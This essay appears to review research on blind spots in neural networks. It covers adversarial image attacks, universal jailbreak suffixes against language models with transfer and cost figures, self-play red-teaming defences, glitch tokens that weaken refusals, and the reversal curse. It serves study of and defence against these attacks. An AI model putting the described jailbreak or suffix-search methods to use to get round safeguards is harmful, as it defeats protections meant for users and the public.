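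These tests are attacks only in a loose sense, because nobody searched for changes that would defeat a particular network, and Fang and colleagues used the same set of artistic images to measure robustness to natural changes. The study therefore provides little evidence about how networks would perform against a determined attacker, and its researchers call for tests with stronger attacks.

### Changes computed to fool the network

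The stronger attacks use the network's gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the error. The attacker changes the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error most, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A common limit is 8/255, meaning that no colour value may change by more than 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see.

The main defence is adversarial training, which runs this attack during training and has the network learn from the altered images. It minimises

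Σ max loss(x′, y)

where the sum runs over the training images x with labels y, and the maximum is over all versions x′ of an image within the limit. Ordinary training uses the loss on x itself. In terms of frequency times error, adversarial training raises the frequency of the attacker's inputs from almost nothing to a large share of the data.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested extra data with and without this defence. They added 500,000 similar pictures from the web to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. A first network labelled the new pictures.

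| Training method | Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 550,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 50,000 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial | 550,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows a blind spot as clear as KataGo's. The network classifies ordinary pictures very accurately but gets every attacked one wrong, although people can still recognize them. Training on eleven times as much data did not prevent this. Adding the same extra pictures raised accuracy on attacked pictures by about seven points when the network also trained against an attacker, so the extra data helped only when the training objective made use of it.

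Half a million pictures is small by the standards of modern pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, includes some larger-scale models. Its main comparison covered eight ImageNet networks, seven of which had learned from images without labels. Averaged over several attacks, the networks lost between 46% and 57% of their original accuracy. The one trained with labels lost 55%, so training without labels helped somewhat in most cases. DINOv2, the family most robust to odd styles and masks in the workshop study, had mixed results against these attacks, so that kind of robustness evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker.

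### Why accuracy takes fewer examples than robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason why a data set large enough for accuracy may be too small for robustness. The paper's model has two classes, and each input consists of d measurements, each carrying a weak signal about the class that is obscured by random noise.

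Suppose an input consists of 10,000 measurements, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier can learn from a single example by using that example's measurements as weights. It multiplies each measurement of a new input by the matching weight and adds up the results. The total averages 10,000 in the direction of the right class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare.

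An attacker who can shift every measurement by up to 0.25 can move the total by about 10,200, which is enough to eliminate the average margin. The weights are mostly noise, but the attacker can use each one to change the total. If the classifier averages 25 examples instead, most of the noise in the weights cancels, and the same attacker can move the total by only about 2,900.

When one example is enough for accuracy, robustness to shifts of size ε takes roughly ε²√d examples, where d is the number of measurements in each example. A hundredfold increase in d therefore makes the requirement ten times larger. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do better in this model, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also found a sign of the problem in practice, when a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new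 ones.

In a second model, where every measurement is either 1 or −1, a classifier needs no extra examples to be robust if it first rounds its input to those values. This may be why researchers had more success with handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

The main reply, from Carmon and colleagues, is that the extra examples don't need labels. In the same mathematical model, a classifier can learn from a few labelled examples, label the rest itself and become robust by training on them. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour later proved a more general version in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022). This favours the prediction, because pretraining uses huge amounts of unlabelled data.

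But the data have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues also worked out what happens if only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant to the task. The number of relevant examples needed then grows by a factor of 1/α. If one in ten is relevant, the classifier needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as many examples in all. Their irrelevant examples are pure noise, whereas a network may learn something useful from unrelated pictures in real web data. Still, in this setting, adding breadth without coverage makes learning less efficient.

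Recent progress has come from more examples of the same kind. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) combines adversarial training with up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10, a thousand times the size of the original training set. The image generator requires no real images beyond that set. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network classifies 95.2% of images correctly under ordinary conditions and 71.8% under attack. On ImageNet, where the limit on the attack's changes is half as large, the best result under attack is 56.1%.

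### Predictive but fragile features

More examples may also fail to help because the network has learned patterns that do predict the label well. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some of these patterns are faint and that an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes to the image. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

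To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as another category, then gave it that wrong label. A picture of a dog might look unchanged to a person but carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each category always received the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, so the alterations must have contained real information about the categories named in the wrong labels.

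If this is right, a larger collection with the same patterns will only reinforce the classifier's reliance on them, much as more ordinary self-play would only have reinforced KataGo's tendency to ignore superko. A broader collection would help only if it included enough images in which the fragile pattern doesn't match the true label, and such images are far more common among an attacker's inputs than on the web.

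The experiment drew several objections. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that some visible information about the new label had leaked into the altered images, enough to explain at least 23.5 of 88 points of accuracy in one version. Leakage is less likely to explain the 43.7%, because the visible content in that version consistently pointed to the wrong category. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that exploit flaws in a single classifier and reveal nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist.

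Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised the objection that matters most for pretraining. They built CIFAR-10 images containing mainly fragile patterns or mainly robust ones, and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which used no labels. With the least successful method, networks trained on fragile patterns reached 31% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary images, while networks trained on robust patterns reached 79%. The fragile patterns seem to be shortcuts that suit learning from labels, so a network that learns in another way might avoid them. It can still have other weaknesses. Even the networks trained without labels on the robust images mostly failed under strong attacks.

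In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks use shared patterns rather than flaws in one network. They trained four more copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights, then checked whether images that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks barely affected the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Flaws peculiar to one network therefore explain many of the weakest attacks, but nearly all attacks at 8/255, the usual strength, use something the networks share.

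Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to build robustness into the data. They generated images containing the patterns that an adversarially trained network relied on, then trained a new network on those images in the ordinary way. Under attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate and the new one 2.0%. The new network had learned fragile patterns even from images made to contain robust ones, so choosing better images did not replace adversarial training.

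## Universal adversarial suffixes against language models

Attackers can also compute inputs that fool language models. They can add an adversarial suffix to a request that the model would normally refuse. The suffix usually looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, but it leaves the request itself readable. Any change to the text is visible, unlike the tiny changes attackers can make to the colours of a picture.

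### One string for many requests

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) by hand, and automated searches for them had little success. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built a search that found them reliably. The search used open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find a single string that would work with many different requests.

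The researchers first built a string using 25 harmful requests on one model, then tested it on 100 new requests. It worked for 98% of them on Vicuna, a small open chat model, and 84% on Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The string's effect therefore did not depend on the wording of the original 25 requests.

They then built three strings on models from two open families, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The table gives attack success rates over 388 requests.

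| Model | Request alone | Best of three suffixes | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix is the other three joined together. The highest figures, such as 86.6% for GPT-3.5, come from trying all four in turn, so they overstate what one string could do. PaLM 2's figures are also inflated because the researchers collected eight answers to each attempt and counted it as a success if any was harmful. A rate of 36.1% over eight answers means an average rate of somewhere between 5% and 36% for a single answer, depending on how consistently the same requests produce harmful answers.

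Even so, most of these models had a blind spot. They refused nearly all the requests when asked directly, but adding a single string changed the outcome for a third to a half of those requests.

Later work found that suffixes transfer less reliably than the word "universal" suggests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer between them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success depends on the model, the request and the suffix, and that suffixes built on a well-defended model worked better on a poorly defended one than the reverse. Zou and colleagues had already noticed that transfer improved during the first half of a long search and then declined as the suffix overfitted to the models used to build it.

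### How current models hold up

The models in the table are more than three years old, and developers have since put much more work into making models resist attacks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the effort required was rising. For requests about biological misuse, one model took about 40 times as much expert time to break as another released six months earlier.

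The research group FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested several hundred thousand prompts, generated automatically by combining known jailbreak techniques, and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost over $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested.

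These tests cover whole products, which may include classifiers that screen requests and answers. A product may therefore resist an attack that would succeed against its language model alone. Anthropic, for example, found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it also set the model's classifiers with a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless uses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model without those outer layers. Astra refused a high proportion of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that had not contributed to its training data. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation, which OpenAI had likewise kept out of training. This is evidence that Astra's resistance generalises from one kind of attack to another. However, the tests cover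 jailbreaks in general and don't give a separate success rate for suffixes.

All these models had broad pretraining, but the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady work on layered defences, and OpenAI credits Astra's results to training for robustness. Neither attributes them to pretraining on more text.

### Whether the suffixes refute the prediction

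One meaningless string disabled refusal across many subjects, in broadly pretrained models from companies with different training data. A person who read the same message would ignore the string and recognise the request. The case against the prediction is that if broad pretraining protected models from systematic failures, it should have protected them from this one.

Universal adversarial suffixes are good evidence that broad pretraining doesn't prevent blind spots. They are weaker evidence about whether language models have fewer blind spots than game engines, because we can't infer the total from a single blind spot.

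The transfer between companies is also less striking because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be why strings built on Vicuna worked so well against OpenAI's models. Vicuna may have picked up some of ChatGPT's refusal habits along with its weaknesses. This can't be the whole explanation, since the strings also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM 2. But Claude 2 resisted almost every attempt, so learning from human text doesn't make the failure unavoidable.

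### The post-training reply

Defenders of the prediction can reply that suffixes attack refusal, which models learn in post-training rather than pretraining. The examples that teach it are mostly typical harmful requests in ordinary language. If the model has hardly ever seen a harmful request followed by a meaningless string, its training has a gap much like KataGo's. On this view, narrow post-training data caused the failure, and the breadth of pretraining is irrelevant.

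Several findings suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse without changing much of what it learned in pretraining. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that their predictions differed most in the first few tokens of the answer and much less later on. A pretrained model has already learned that detailed help rarely follows an apology for being unable to help, so safety training can succeed on ordinary requests just by making the apology a likely opening. An attack that changes the opening may undo most of the protection.

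*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that further training on as few as ten harmful examples can remove a model's refusals.

Meade and colleagues provide the most direct support for attributing the vulnerability to post-training. They compared models trained to refuse by imitating example answers with models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. The models trained by imitation refused many unsafe requests but were highly vulnerable to suffixes. Those trained on comparisons were extremely hard to break, even when the search for a suffix ran directly on them. Training on comparisons does not guarantee robustness, since Llama 2 Chat had it too and still answered 84% of new requests in the experiment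 by Zou and colleagues. But if the method of post-training can make this much difference, post-training must be a large part of the explanation.

This evidence supports the reply's claim that the weakness lies in post-training, but it doesn't show that the range of examples is the cause. The two groups were trained with different methods as well as different data, so the training objective may matter as much as the range of examples. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to use one post-training method and vary only the kinds of harmful request in the training data.

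*Beyond Safe Data* proposes teaching safety during pretraining instead. If refusal fails because it comes from a small set of examples added at the end of training, spreading safety material throughout pretraining should make suffixes less effective. To test this, researchers would need to compare the resulting model with one given the same material in post-training, so that only the timing differed.

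The reply also narrows the prediction. People use language models after post-training, which determines the final form of most of the behaviour developers care about. If broad pretraining protects only what a model learned in pretraining, it offers little protection for skills and rules that developers add later.

### Attacks on simple classification tasks

One way to test the reply is to attack something other than refusal. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this with six tasks where a model chooses between two answers. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested several sizes of the newer Qwen2.5 on four of the tasks.

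| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy of the largest Pythia model before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 95.5% |
| Password Match | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% |
| Word Length | Which of two words is longer | 96.0% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations is less harmful | 68.8% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations is more helpful | 60.9% |

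The researchers trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task and then searched for a ten-token suffix that would change its answer. They built a new suffix for every input, which is a stronger attack than using one suffix for all inputs. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate the success rate.

Suffixes worked on these tasks too. The first four give the strongest evidence because the models were accurate on them without a suffix. None of the four involves a refusal, and some involve things that human text covers very well, such as opinions about films. In the password and word-length tasks, the instructions told the model to ignore anything after the words to be compared. A person could easily follow that instruction, but the models often failed to.

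Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, larger models were no safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

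The researchers also tested whether the attack could overcome refusals in versions of Qwen2.5 that had been through safety training. Every increase in size made these models more robust. The researchers attribute this to the safety training, arguing that larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

These results rule out the simplest form of the reply, that suffixes exploit something peculiar to refusal. But pretraining could still be robust and whatever developers add afterwards fragile, because the classifiers also learned their tasks from a small data set, and none of its 20,000 examples ended in an adversarial suffix. A cleaner test would attack a model that has only been pretrained, on a task it learned that way, such as completing a well-known fact.

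The experiment also did not vary the breadth of pretraining. All the Pythia models were trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of model size. Qwen2.5 was trained on 60 times as many tokens and was still vulnerable, but it differs from Pythia in too many other ways to show the effect of the extra text. The experiments on image classifiers are a better test of whether more data helps, and in them it gave little protection against computed attacks.

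### What adversarial training adds

Adding attacked examples helped much more than adding parameters. In each round, Howe and colleagues created 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Those rounds used only 1,000 distinct attacked examples, while the earlier training on 20,000 ordinary examples had given no such protection. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

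This is what the coverage explanation predicts. Training against one search method protected the models against a weaker method that also added a suffix. When the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. KataGo's training on known rings had similar limits, though among the language models, the larger ones generalised further than the small ones.

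Howe and colleagues then compared costs. They measured how much computing power an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time, and how this rises as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If A is the attacker's cost and D is the defender's, the relationship is roughly

A = c · Dˢ

where c depends on the model. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size in their main test on spam, so doubling the defender's spending less than doubled the attacker's cost. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much to make the attack ten times as expensive.

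This favours the attacker, but the formula compares how fast each side's compute grows, not the total each side uses. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment needs more compute for every input. Larger models also took more compute to attack when the same relative amount of compute went into defence. If that trend continues, defending a sufficiently large model could eventually take less compute than attacking it. The researchers present this as an extrapolation, and the defender gained even less from added compute against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

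### Self-play as a defence

Adversarial training needs a supply of attacks, and a fixed collection soon goes out of date. One solution is to train an attacker and a defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles.

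The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender answers, and a separate model judges the result. The defender loses points for giving harmful help and for refusing a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything. The attacker's score is the opposite of the defender's. Both roles can reason privately before they write.

In theory, this should work. Suppose a plain refusal scores zero and anything harmful scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its score at a Nash equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the judge would therefore rate every answer as safe. But idealised self-play in Go comes with a similar guarantee, and KataGo was far from unbeatable.

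The practical results were good, though smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, but that figure compares self-play with a defender that lacked an extra stage of training on ordinary conversations. Both defenders in the table had that extra training.

| Measure | Defender trained on fixed attacks | Defender trained by self-play |
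|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| Attack success, DAN | 45.2% | 39.6% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 89.4% | 80.6% |

On the first test, the like-for-like reduction is 44%. Some of the added safety may come from the self-play model being more cautious in general, since it also refused more requests that only looked harmful.

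Self-play also produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The fixed defender's weaknesses never changed, so that attacker settled on a few tricks and used them for almost any request. In self-play, a trick stops working once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

Self-play widened coverage in Self-RedTeam, contrary to the explanation that self-play narrows it, because the attacker and defender have different roles. Two copies of KataGo both evaluate rings as safe, so neither has much reason to attack them. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker is rewarded mainly for the defender's mistakes, as judged by a third model. If that model makes the same mistake as the defender, the mistake would still go unnoticed.

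Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that one model should not play both attacker and defender, because learning to write attacks interferes with learning to resist them. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models, so it isn't strictly self-play. They also dropped the rule that one side's loss is the other's gain. Under that rule, the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests.

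They tested the finished defenders with attacks built specifically against each one. The results below are for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable prompts (PAIR) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Readable prompts (TAP) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Suffix search | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame made readable attacks much less successful, but about a quarter of the suffix attacks still worked. The suffix figure was almost the same on a Llama model, at 24.4%. Paulus and colleagues had trained the defender only against readable text, so a gap in coverage is the obvious explanation, though it doesn't fully fit the evidence. Self-RedTeam also trains on readable text, yet on the Qwen model it lowered the success of suffixes far more than that of readable prompts. Some protection evidently carries over from readable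 attacks to suffixes, but nobody has established why.

Letting the attacker keep learning also helped. When the researchers trained the attacker only to write in the right format and not to get better at attacking, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% in the full version. But the Llama defender answered only 69.9% of the disguised harmless requests after training, down from 98.8% before.

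OpenAI now uses this approach on a large scale. It trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, which earns rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earn rewards for resisting them and for finishing their tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. OpenAI says that resistance to these instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476.

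### Suffixes and rings

The attacks on language models and on KataGo both depended on a search against a fixed model. For language models, typing at random would not produce a working suffix. Both attacks also partly carried over to other models.

A suffix is very different from a ring, which is a legal position that Go players understand well enough to carry out the attack by hand. The suffix is text that no person would write, and reading one doesn't teach anybody how to write another because there is no known idea behind it.

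Human data might help fix a Go engine's blind spot, since people could play out thousands of ring positions and add them to its training. A larger collection of human writing would still contain almost no adversarial suffixes, so developers can get examples only by running a search. However, they can block text that looks too improbable for a person to have written, while a Go engine can't refuse to play on a board with a ring. Howe and colleagues built such a filter, but a search that favours more natural-looking strings got past it on a random sample.

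Readable prompts also broke the original Qwen model nearly half the time, and FAR.AI's testers found some of the building blocks of their successful jailbreaks on public forums, where people had written them. These findings make one possible defense of the prediction less convincing, namely that gibberish suffixes are an unfair test because learning from people should only be expected to help with things people do.

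## Failures from tokens, attention and the direction of training text

Some language models also fail at simple tasks when nobody is attacking them, such as counting the letters in a common word, copying a short string, or recalling a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned. Researchers suspect that these failures come at least as much from how a model takes in or processes text as from the range of text it learned from. If they are right, adding more text of the usual kind may not help.

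### Counting letters

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the model doesn't receive letters. "Strawberry" might become three numbers, standing for "st", "raw" and "berry", and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that it contains two r's. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives this as the reason most models at the time made the famous mistake of saying that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. It also reports that ChatGPT answered correctly when users asked it to list the letters in order first and then count the r's in its list.

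Studies disagree about how much tokens explain errors in counting letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) calls them a key cause, because a model that can't identify the letters in the first token goes wrong from the start. But *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the main difficulty is the counting itself. *CharBench* (2025) also found that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word.

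One suggested reason for these errors closely resembles Wu's account of KataGo and rings. Most letters appear in a word once or not at all, so a model that always answers "0" or "1" will usually be right. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, and that overall accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

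Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, doubts the token explanation because "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens must be familiar. But a model can see the token "berry" in a million recipes without learning to spell it, because that requires text that spells words out, which is much rarer.

Changing the model's design can supply the missing information directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that receives the letters of each token along with the token. It did 14.8% better at counting letters, but it never spelled a word backwards, and when asked to reverse "wheat", for example, it wrote the word unchanged.

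Newer models can avoid many of these errors by reasoning before they answer. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example, got "strawberry" right by going through the word and then checking its answer, which took about 22 seconds. However, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes a letter-counting test of six models that graded only their final answers, because models often numbered the letters correctly in their reasoning and then gave the wrong total.

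Models still sometimes miscount letters. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but users soon found that it miscounted those in "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). In June, Yank-Jacobs found that ChatGPT still had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week. A few public failures don't give an error rate, but they suggest that a correct answer for "strawberry" is poor evidence that a model can count letters in general.

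### Tokens that training text hardly contains

Some tokens cause much stranger failures. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe noticing a group of odd tokens while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each token. The embeddings of these tokens were close to the average of all the embeddings. ChatGPT couldn't repeat the tokens. When asked to, it gave "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan". A version of GPT-3 responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

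Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the ones GPT-3 had trouble with. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were mostly fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so produced bizarre answers, and people now call them glitch tokens.

Glitch tokens arise because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If that string is then missing from the model's training text, the model never learns what the token means. Several glitch tokens were the usernames of people who had posted huge numbers of comments in a Reddit forum where members count upwards together. The names appeared often enough to get their own tokens, but developers had good reason to filter comments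 that contained only a number out of the training text.

Land and Bartolo (2024) tested this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*. In models with separate input and output embeddings, a token that never appears in the training text provides no training signal for its input embedding, which stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo used this pattern to pick out the 2% of tokens in each model that looked least trained, then checked whether the model could repeat them. In OLMo, whose training text is public, the embeddings closely reflected how often each token had occurred in training.

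Their results also include two useful comparisons between models that share a tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed bad tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 tested |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 tested |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text that its developers had used to build the tokenizer, whereas OLMo was trained on different text. The models also differ in other ways, but the large gap between them is good evidence that the mismatch in text causes the failure. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed bad token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

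Glitch tokens are probably the clearest example of a coverage gap inside a broad corpus. They almost never appear in the training text, so their errors add very little to the sum of frequency times error from the first section, and training barely corrects them. A million more books would help only if they contained the missing strings. Building the tokenizer from the model's own training text would also help, without making that text any broader.

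The problem persists in current open models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed 12% to 20% of the tokens as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%, but the figures aren't comparable because Tang and colleagues counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or say how many characters it had. Their total therefore includes many ordinary spelling and counting errors.

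In one example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and the model instead described a game about building forts. The model had the relevant knowledge but couldn't access it through that token.

Tang and colleagues therefore left the models unchanged and replaced each glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same string. This fixed 85% of the failures on average. The choice of shorter tokens mattered, since undoing the tokenizer's last merge fixed only 38% to 44% of failures on three of the models. Like the hand-written code that reads ladders for KataGo, the patch works around a weakness that the network still has.

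Glitch tokens can also weaken refusals. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and the patch reduced this to 6.1%. This complicates the defence that refusals fail only because post-training is narrow, since a gap left by pretraining also contributes here.

There is less evidence about the leading closed models. When asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 gave a Malayalam word for "people". Tang and colleagues also cite a case involving Claude Opus 5, but its cause seems different. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes how Claude received a message consisting of "see the below" and a dash, and invented the missing text. Those words are common, and the problem was that the message was incomplete.

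### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models that learn "A is B" in training often can't infer "B is A". For example, a model that learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, though a person who learned the same fact usually could.

The researchers used invented celebrities so that the answers couldn't already be in the models' training data. Some fine-tuning sentences gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others gave the description first. Each set contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. A third set gave other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

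| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The first row's 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For facts learned with the name first, the reversed question made the correct name no more likely than a random one, so there was no sign of partial knowledge. Larger models, more training examples and different training settings didn't help.

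A test of facts about real people gave weaker evidence. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already produced in the first direction, which makes the contrast look clearer than it is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders appeared in GPT-4's training text, but people presumably write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more often than the reverse.

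The reversal curse doesn't occur when the fact is in the prompt. A model that has just read "A is B" can easily answer a question about B. It can also learn to answer in both directions if its training text states the fact both ways. So models can reverse a statement in the prompt but don't do the same with facts they learned in only one direction. This is a problem for the argument that general rules in human text let a model do without examples, since the model can apply the rule in a prompt but still needs training text that states the fact in both directions.

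*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the pretraining objective, which is only to predict the next token. Training on the sentence "A is B" makes a model more likely to produce B after A, but doesn't train it to predict A after B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by hiding words in the training sentences and having models fill them in. They compared a model that reads the words on both sides of a gap with an ordinary left-to-right model, which saw a copy of the sentence with gaps and then had to predict the full version.

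| Test set | Reads both sides | Left to right, with gaps | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero when the researchers never hid A, so that the model never had to predict it. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction also scored close to zero on all these sets. In the set of simple facts, the model saw all but 200 of the 20,000 facts in both directions during training, yet next-token training did not teach it to reverse the remaining 200.

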